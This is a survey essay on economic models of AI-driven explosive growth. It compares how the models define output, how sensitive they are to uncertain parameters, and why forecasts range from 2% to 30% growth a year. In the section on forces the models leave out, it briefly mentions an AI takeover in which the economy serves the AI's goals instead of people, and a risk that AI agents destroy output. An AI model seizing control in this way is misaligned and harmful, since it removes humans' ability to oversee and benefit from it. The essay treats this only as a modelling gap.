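The same problem arises during the transition, when industries grow at very different rates. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* therefore gives no single date at which the economy doubles, and instead uses the output of utilities as a proxy, because every industry needs them. This proxy is conservative, since machinery and metals would have grown much more by the time utilities doubled.

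But energy is an imperfect proxy. If machines needed half as much energy, the economy could make twice as many goods with no growth in utilities. Switching from fuels to electricity, by contrast, raises demand for electricity without adding any goods.

Physical output also leaves out what goods are worth to people. A tonne of steel counts the same whether it goes into a hospital or a warship. The transition model assumes that people keep buying today's goods in today's proportions, so it cannot include a cure for cancer or a new kind of entertainment. It also has no market prices, so it cannot show human services becoming expensive or robots becoming almost free.

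Binder calculates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months, as would the goods and services reaching people. This applies only to what machines can make, not to services that people perform.

### Comparing the models

The main models use the word output for different things:

| Model | What output means | Example of a headline result |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Amount of one good that people can consume or turn into machines | Growth of 30% a year |
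| GATE | World output of one good, made from many tasks | Growth of 30% once AI does 50–70% of tasks |
| Davidson and colleagues | Amount of one good, tracked alongside three technologies | A singularity within six years |
| Jones and Tonetti | Income from many tasks that substitute poorly for each other | Growth of 2.5% by 2075 |
| Binder, steady growth | Physical output of every industry, all growing together | Output doubles about yearly |
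| Binder, transition | Output of utilities | First doubling in about four years |
| Forethought, on AI research | AI progress, not goods | Progress probably accelerates |

GDP growth of 30% a year and physical output that doubles every year could describe the same economy. In the first year of the robot example, the number of robots doubles and GDP grows by 34%. If the number of factories were doubling while GDP grew by 3% a year, Binder's forecast and a forecast of slow GDP growth could both be correct.

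Different definitions of output explain only part of the disagreement. In Jones and Tonetti's model, tasks count for less in output as they become cheaper, much as robots do in chained GDP, so the model would show slower growth than a count of machines. But their cautious scenario also assumes that machines take over new tasks no faster than in the past, whereas Binder starts from full automation. That difference would remain even if both models used the same weights to calculate output.

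A singularity in technology need not produce one in GDP. Trammell describes a hypothetical economy in which every good eventually becomes free and unlimited, each at a different date. People keep moving their spending to goods that are still scarce, so GDP growth stays constant at 400% a year. Something similar has already happened with digital copies of old books. Anyone can open as many free copies of *The Canterbury Tales* as they like, but readers spend their money on new books.

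## How far the results can be trusted

Two modellers who agree on what output means can still forecast 2% growth and 30% growth for the same decade. One of them may have a number wrong, such as the cost of an AI worker, or may use the wrong equations, such as ones that treat tasks as easy to substitute for one another. A model may also leave out something that decides the outcome, such as a war. Better measurements can correct a wrong number, but they can't make up for leaving governments out of a model.

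### How one uncertain number changes the date

Suppose output starts at 1 and grows at a continuous rate of 30% a year, and that this rate changes as output rises:

growth rate = 0.3 × output^e

The exponent e measures how strongly growth feeds on itself. Solving the equation gives

output after t years = (1 − 0.3et)^(−1/e)

If e is positive, this becomes infinite when 0.3et reaches 1, so the singularity comes after 1/(0.3e) years.

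| e | Growth rate once output has doubled | Output after 1 year | After 5 years | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 28% | 1.34 | 4.0 | never |
| 0 | 30% | 1.35 | 4.5 | never |
| 0.1 | 32% | 1.36 | 5.1 | after 33 years |
| 0.5 | 42% | 1.38 | 16 | after 6.7 years |
| 1 | 60% | 1.43 | infinite | after 3.3 years |

The formula for the date is the same as in the model by Davidson and colleagues, with e in place of the sum minus 1. Existing evidence hardly narrows e down. Outside computer chips, the learning curves that Forethought collected show costs falling by 7% to 50% per doubling, which corresponds to e between about 0.1 and 1. Watching the economy would not quickly determine e either. After a year, output would have risen by 35% if e were 0 and by 38% if e were 0.5, a difference that statisticians could easily miss in an economy changing so fast.

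Spreading probability over the possible values of e does not always give a usable average date for the singularity. Suppose every value between 0 and 0.5 is equally likely. The middle value, 0.25, puts the singularity 13 years away, but the average date is infinite, because the dates grow so fast as e approaches zero that even very unlikely values dominate the average. An e of 0.001, for example, puts the singularity more than 3,000 years away. A simulation will still produce a finite average, but it grows with the number of draws: typically about 60 years for a thousand values of e and about 100 for a million. If e could also be zero or negative, the singularity would never happen in some cases, and the average date would be undefined.

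The chance of a singularity by a given date is still well defined. In this example, it is 33% within 10 years, 67% within 20 and 78% within 30. If there is also an even chance that e is zero, these figures halve. They depend entirely on the probabilities assumed for e, not on how long the computer runs.

Averages also mislead in less extreme models. In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2025) ran a growth model a thousand times to 2045 with different parameter values. A few runs with enormous growth pull up the averages. Growth was on average 3.8 percentage points a year faster with AI agents that can replace workers than with AI tools that only assist them, but the median difference was 2.6 points. The economy with agents ended up on average about 3.6 times as large as the one with tools, but it would be only about 1.7 times as large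 at the median growth rates.

Sytsma grades each parameter by the evidence for it. The parameter that matters most, the number of AI workers that a unit of computing power can support, is among the least known. He calls it highly speculative and varies it a thousandfold. Another parameter, which he grades as pure speculation, describes how AI researchers would change the difficulty of finding new ideas. Changing it by 0.01 can change the growth difference by one to three percentage points. The simulation therefore shows how common a result is within the ranges Sytsma chose, not how likely it is in the world.

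### Why published forecasts differ so much

Acemoglu (2025), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, estimates that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. He gets this low figure by multiplying the share of tasks that AI affects by the average saving on each. According to OODA Loop's *A new look at the economics of AI*, he expects AI to be able to do only about 5% of tasks profitably in that time, which implies an average saving of about 13%. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* reports a corresponding rise in GDP of 1.1–1.6%.

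| Forecast | What AI can do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, ten years | About 5% of tasks profitably | About 0.1–0.2 points of extra growth a year |
| Sytsma's tools, 2025–2045 | Assist people but replace nobody | Growth of 2.0% a year, 0.2 points more than without AI |
| Sytsma's agents, 2025–2045 | Replace any worker or researcher | Growth of 5.8% a year on average (median 4.6%) |
| GATE, default run | Eventually every task | Growth above 30% once AI does 50–70% of tasks |

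Sytsma's two cases show most clearly how much the premise about automation matters, because they start from the same economy and use nearly the same equations. AI that assists people adds 0.2 percentage points to growth, close to Acemoglu's figure. AI that can replace people adds 4.0 points on average, so about 95% of that gain comes from changing the premise. Sytsma calls the direction of the result unsurprising, since the size of the human population limits growth by definition when AI is only a tool. He also assumes that an AI agent can perfectly replace a human, and says growth would be much lower if the two complemented each other.

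Acemoglu's premise has a similar effect in GATE, and would keep its production formula from producing explosive growth. If AI could do an unlimited amount of another 5% of tasks, and people moved to the other 95%, GATE's formula for combining tasks would give a rise in effective labour of at most 14%. Over ten years, that is 1.3% a year. The gain in output would be smaller, because output also needs ordinary capital.

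Putting GATE's premise into Acemoglu's formula works less well. If AI could do every task at the same 13% saving, the formula would give a total gain of only 13%. It adds up savings on work the economy already does, which is reasonable for small changes, but it doesn't allow the number of AI workers to grow. So the assumption about automation explains most of the gap, but its full effect appears only in a model where machines can accumulate.

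The remaining difference between Sytsma's results with agents and GATE's comes partly from investment. Sytsma lets the economy invest between 0.3% and 10% of GDP a year in new computing hardware, while GATE's planner starts by putting about a quarter of world output into AI. Growth in Sytsma's model also depends on how far AI takes over research. AI agents add little when they make up less than a quarter of researchers, but when they make up more than 90%, growth by 2045 is at least 25 percentage points faster than with tools, close to GATE's results.

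### What GATE can be used for

In a review that Epoch AI published, the economist Ben Golub praises GATE for connecting the details of AI development to standard growth theory. He expects it to structure debate, because its explicit formulas give economists "a starting point to argue about". His main criticism is that the model fixes how well people and AI complement each other, whereas an AI that first does routine work for an experienced employee may later replace or supervise that employee. Golub suspects that many of the model's qualitative predictions would change if this relationship could change over time or vary widely across the economy.

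Golub also points out that GATE has only a planner, and that adding taxes and subsidies on investment would take little work and be useful for policy. The planner's objective leaves out the harm AI might do, such as loss of control over weapons or political instability. Companies don't pay for such harm either, so Golub thinks it isn't obvious that the world invests too little in AI research. This weakens the case for reading GATE's enormous optimal investment as advice.

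In its documentation, Epoch AI recommends GATE for studying the general pattern of automation and describes its numbers as much less reliable. It also warns that the computer may fail to find the best investment plan for some parameter values, so a surprising result could be an error. Users can check by changing a parameter slightly. If the result changes sharply, the calculation has probably gone wrong.

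In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin report testing the model on their podcast and finding that even the most pessimistic settings they could enter gave growth of 10% a year by 2030. They think such a model should allow for the possibility that growth doesn't take off at all. They also see little justification for the curve that relates computing power to automation, or for using one elasticity for every pair of tasks, which assumes that trimming hedges and driving buses substitute for each other as easily as any other two tasks.

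Running GATE thousands of times will not show how likely slow growth is if none of the available settings produces it. The tests by Potlogea and Ho have a similar limit. When they made research less rewarding, investors doubtful and workers unable to change tasks, all at once, growth was still 12% a year when AI did 40% of tasks. The result is robust to those three changes, but it might not hold under a different account of how automation works.

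Potlogea and Ho also recognise the opposite danger, that a modeller who keeps adding bottlenecks until the results look sensible may be forcing the model to give the expected answer. They are somewhat reassured that critics attack GATE from both sides. Sceptics say it neglects robots and the slow spread of technology, while some AI researchers say it makes software improve too slowly. But errors in opposite directions cancel only if they are about the same size.

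### Forces the models leave out

An existing model could include some missing forces as numbers, but those that involve people or governments reacting to one another would require new equations.

| Force | What a parameter could capture | What would need a different model |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Fewer automated tasks, slower permits, taxes on investment | Rules that tighten after accidents |
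| Slow adoption | A delay before firms use new machines | Firms that wait for each other |
| War | Destroyed capital, spending on weapons | Rival countries, attacks on key suppliers |
| Political control | A different savings rate | Rulers who decide who gets the output |
| AI takeover | A yearly risk that human consumption ends | An economy that serves the AI's goals |
| Financial crisis | Several years of low investment | Debts, bankruptcies and panics |

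Erdil and Besiroglu consider it unlikely that regulation would block explosive growth. AI promises both wealth and military power, so they expect controls on it to be imperfect, as controls on nuclear weapons have been. Training an AI system also gets cheaper as algorithms and chips improve, so enforcing a ban would take ever more surveillance. They cite England, which tried to stop skilled workers and textile machinery from leaving the country. Smugglers got both out, and the government repealed the laws by the 1840s. But England wanted its own factories to use the technology, so the example is weak evidence about governments that want to limit a technology at home.

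To assess the effect of slow adoption, Erdil and Besiroglu consider a ten-thousandfold rise in output. Spread evenly over 80 years, it would mean growth of 12% a year. They think the transition would take 30 to 40 years at the slowest. Growth would then average 36% a year over 30 years, which is above the threshold for explosive growth, or 26% over 40 years, which is below it. But the rise would probably be uneven. If tasks are hard to substitute for one another, most of the growth would come near the end, when automating the last tasks removes the last bottlenecks.

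Erdil and Besiroglu treat unreliability as a limit on how many tasks AI can do, since people would have to supervise the rest. If a quarter of tasks had to stay with humans and the elasticity of substitution were one third, output could rise at most eightfold. At 30% growth a year, it would reach that limit in eight years. They think both assumptions are rather pessimistic.

A single parameter can leave out much of what matters about a war. In Binder's economy, which grows at 0.59 a year after allowing for mining and construction delays, destroying half of every industry's capital would set the economy back by one doubling, or about 14 months. Destroying the only factories that make an essential machine could stop the expansion for much longer. Sytsma's model has only one economy, so it can't include a war between two countries or the reasons for starting one. Binder points out that if output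 doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times as much production. A country that was falling behind might therefore prefer to attack early.

Political control could speed up or slow growth. Binder warns that governments which no longer need citizens as taxpayers or soldiers could ignore them, as some oil-rich states already do. Such a government could speed up growth by cutting consumption and building more factories, which would make most people poorer. It could also slow growth by banning robots that threatened its power. A growth model can represent the cut in consumption as a higher savings rate, but it can't represent the reasons for the cut or who would resist it.

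A financial crisis also involves more than a few years of low investment. GATE's planner cannot go bankrupt or panic, and Binder's model has no lenders. In a real boom, companies would borrow to build factories, and if robot prices fell, they could be unable to repay. Other firms could buy and finish the factories, but investors might take years to trust such projects again.

The production equations could still hold after an AI takeover. Factories would go on doubling, but their output would no longer serve people, so a correct growth forecast would be no guide to human welfare. Sytsma excludes this possibility by assuming that AI agents are safe. Even so, he finds that safety and other benefits worth 1.2 to 2.8 times current annual GDP would be enough to justify limiting AI to tools until 2045. By his formula, a 10% chance that agents destroy all output from the start would cancel their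 economic advantage under the mildest risk aversion he considers, and any chance of such destruction would cancel it under all the stronger settings.

### Do these forces delay growth or stop it?

Binder thinks bans and restraint in investment would mostly delay an industrial explosion, because competition would undermine both. He argues that if one American state banned the robots, another would welcome the factories, and that even an agreement between the United States and China would have to cover every other country. Countries would remain tempted to allow the robots, because any that did would be vastly richer within a few years. He considers slow adoption even less important, since it would add only a few years, which hardly matters when nobody knows whether AI able to do human work will arrive in 2030 or 2050.

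This argument is stronger against a ban in one country than against forces that act everywhere, such as a world war or an AI takeover. It also depends on incentives that his model doesn't include. The model calculates how fast the factories could grow if somebody built them, but the claim that somebody will is a separate political judgement.

When Vasco Grilo shared Moorhouse's interview with Binder, he pointed out the difference between a possible explosion and a likely one. Estimating the probability of an explosion would require estimating the chance that machines learn every necessary job, that governments allow the factories, that investors pay for them, and that no disaster intervenes. Binder's calculation helps estimate what would happen once those conditions were met.

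How such estimates combine depends on whether the obstacles are independent. With three obstacles that each have a 20% chance of blocking explosive growth, the chance that at least one does is 49% if they are independent, but could be as low as 20% if they all depend on the same fact. Erdil and Besiroglu note that several objections are much stronger if tasks are hard to substitute for each other, so these objections tend to be right or wrong together.

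### What history can test

In 1945 Leontief accurately projected American steel demand for 1950, but this tested only part of what Binder needs. The projection depended on industries' use of steel staying fairly stable for five years, and Leontief didn't have to predict how fast the economy could reorganise. One successful projection also doesn't show how large the errors usually are.

Older history is one test of the research loop. Erdil and Besiroglu list three patterns that fit the theory that more people produce more ideas. Growth accelerated while better technology allowed the population to grow, it stopped accelerating when population growth slowed in the twentieth century, and long-run growth at the frontier has never far exceeded the fastest population growth rate, about 3% a year. This is moderately good evidence that growth depends on the number of people who can work and think.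 But the data for distant centuries are poor, and some economists give more weight to institutions such as property rights.

There is little historical evidence about growth of 30% a year. China grew about 10% a year for long periods while catching up with richer countries, and about 15% in its best years. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, the economist Matt Clancy accepts that such episodes make faster growth more credible. He adds that economists don't usually attribute them to a sudden influx of intelligence, and that earlier transformative technologies didn't lead to explosive growth. Both points are correct, but neither shows how fast an economy that can manufacture its own workers would grow, because no such economy has existed.

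### What the figures of late 2026 show

By the second half of 2026, AI systems had solved open problems in mathematics but had not caused explosive growth. US productivity growth was solid but unremarkable, and most people still had the same kinds of jobs. This makes GATE's default run look even less plausible, since the world economy would have to go from ordinary growth to 23% in 2027. Benzell and Fradkin had put the odds of that at about one in a thousand.

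The figures don't test what would happen after full automation, because machines still can't do most physical jobs. They would also reveal the start of an industrial explosion quite late. In an illustrative economy, an automated sector that makes up 1% of output doubles every year while everything else grows by 2%:

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of total output | 3.0% | 3.9% | 5.7% | 8.9% | 15% | 24% | 38% |

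Growth would be typical of a good year in the first year and explosive in the seventh. If the sector started at 0.1% of output, the same path would begin about three years later. The table also uses fixed prices. If robots became much cheaper, official GDP could miss much of the later growth too.

Strong growth in the next few years wouldn't prove the models right, because building data centres raises GDP whether or not the AI inside them later makes anyone more productive. More informative measures would be how many jobs machines complete without help, how much of the equipment in robot factories was made by robots, and whether output takes less time to double each time.

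### How to read a result from these models

Quoting a model's result without its conditions makes it look far more certain than it is. Binder's one-year doubling time, for example, holds only if machines can do every job, industry already has the right mix of factories, and owners reinvest everything. Changing any of these conditions changes the doubling time.

A model's thresholds are usually more reliable than its dates. Erdil and Besiroglu's formula gives explosive growth at a 20% savings rate if an AI worker costs less than about $15,000, and future prices can show whether that condition holds. The date of a singularity depends on far more, including the initial growth rate and how strongly growth feeds on itself. But a threshold helps little when the best estimate lies almost exactly on it, as it does for self-improving software when β is 1.

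When the inputs are uncertain, a range is more informative than an average. Sytsma estimates the value of bringing self-copying AI agents forward by one year. With future output discounted at 8% a year, the median estimate is 60% of current annual GDP, and the 5th and 95th percentiles are 20% and 380%. The median alone would not show that the value could be six times as large. The range reflects uncertainty about the inputs but not about whether the equations are right.

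Comparing models built in different ways helps show how far their results can be trusted. Models that share an assumption can agree because they share an error, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. When forecasts differ, averaging them doesn't help much, since an average of 2% and 30% describes neither a slow future nor an explosive one. Changing one assumption at a time until the models agree is more useful. Limiting AI to automating another 5% of tasks brings GATE's forecast most of the way to Acemoglu's, so the two differ mainly in their assumptions about how much work AI will be able to do.
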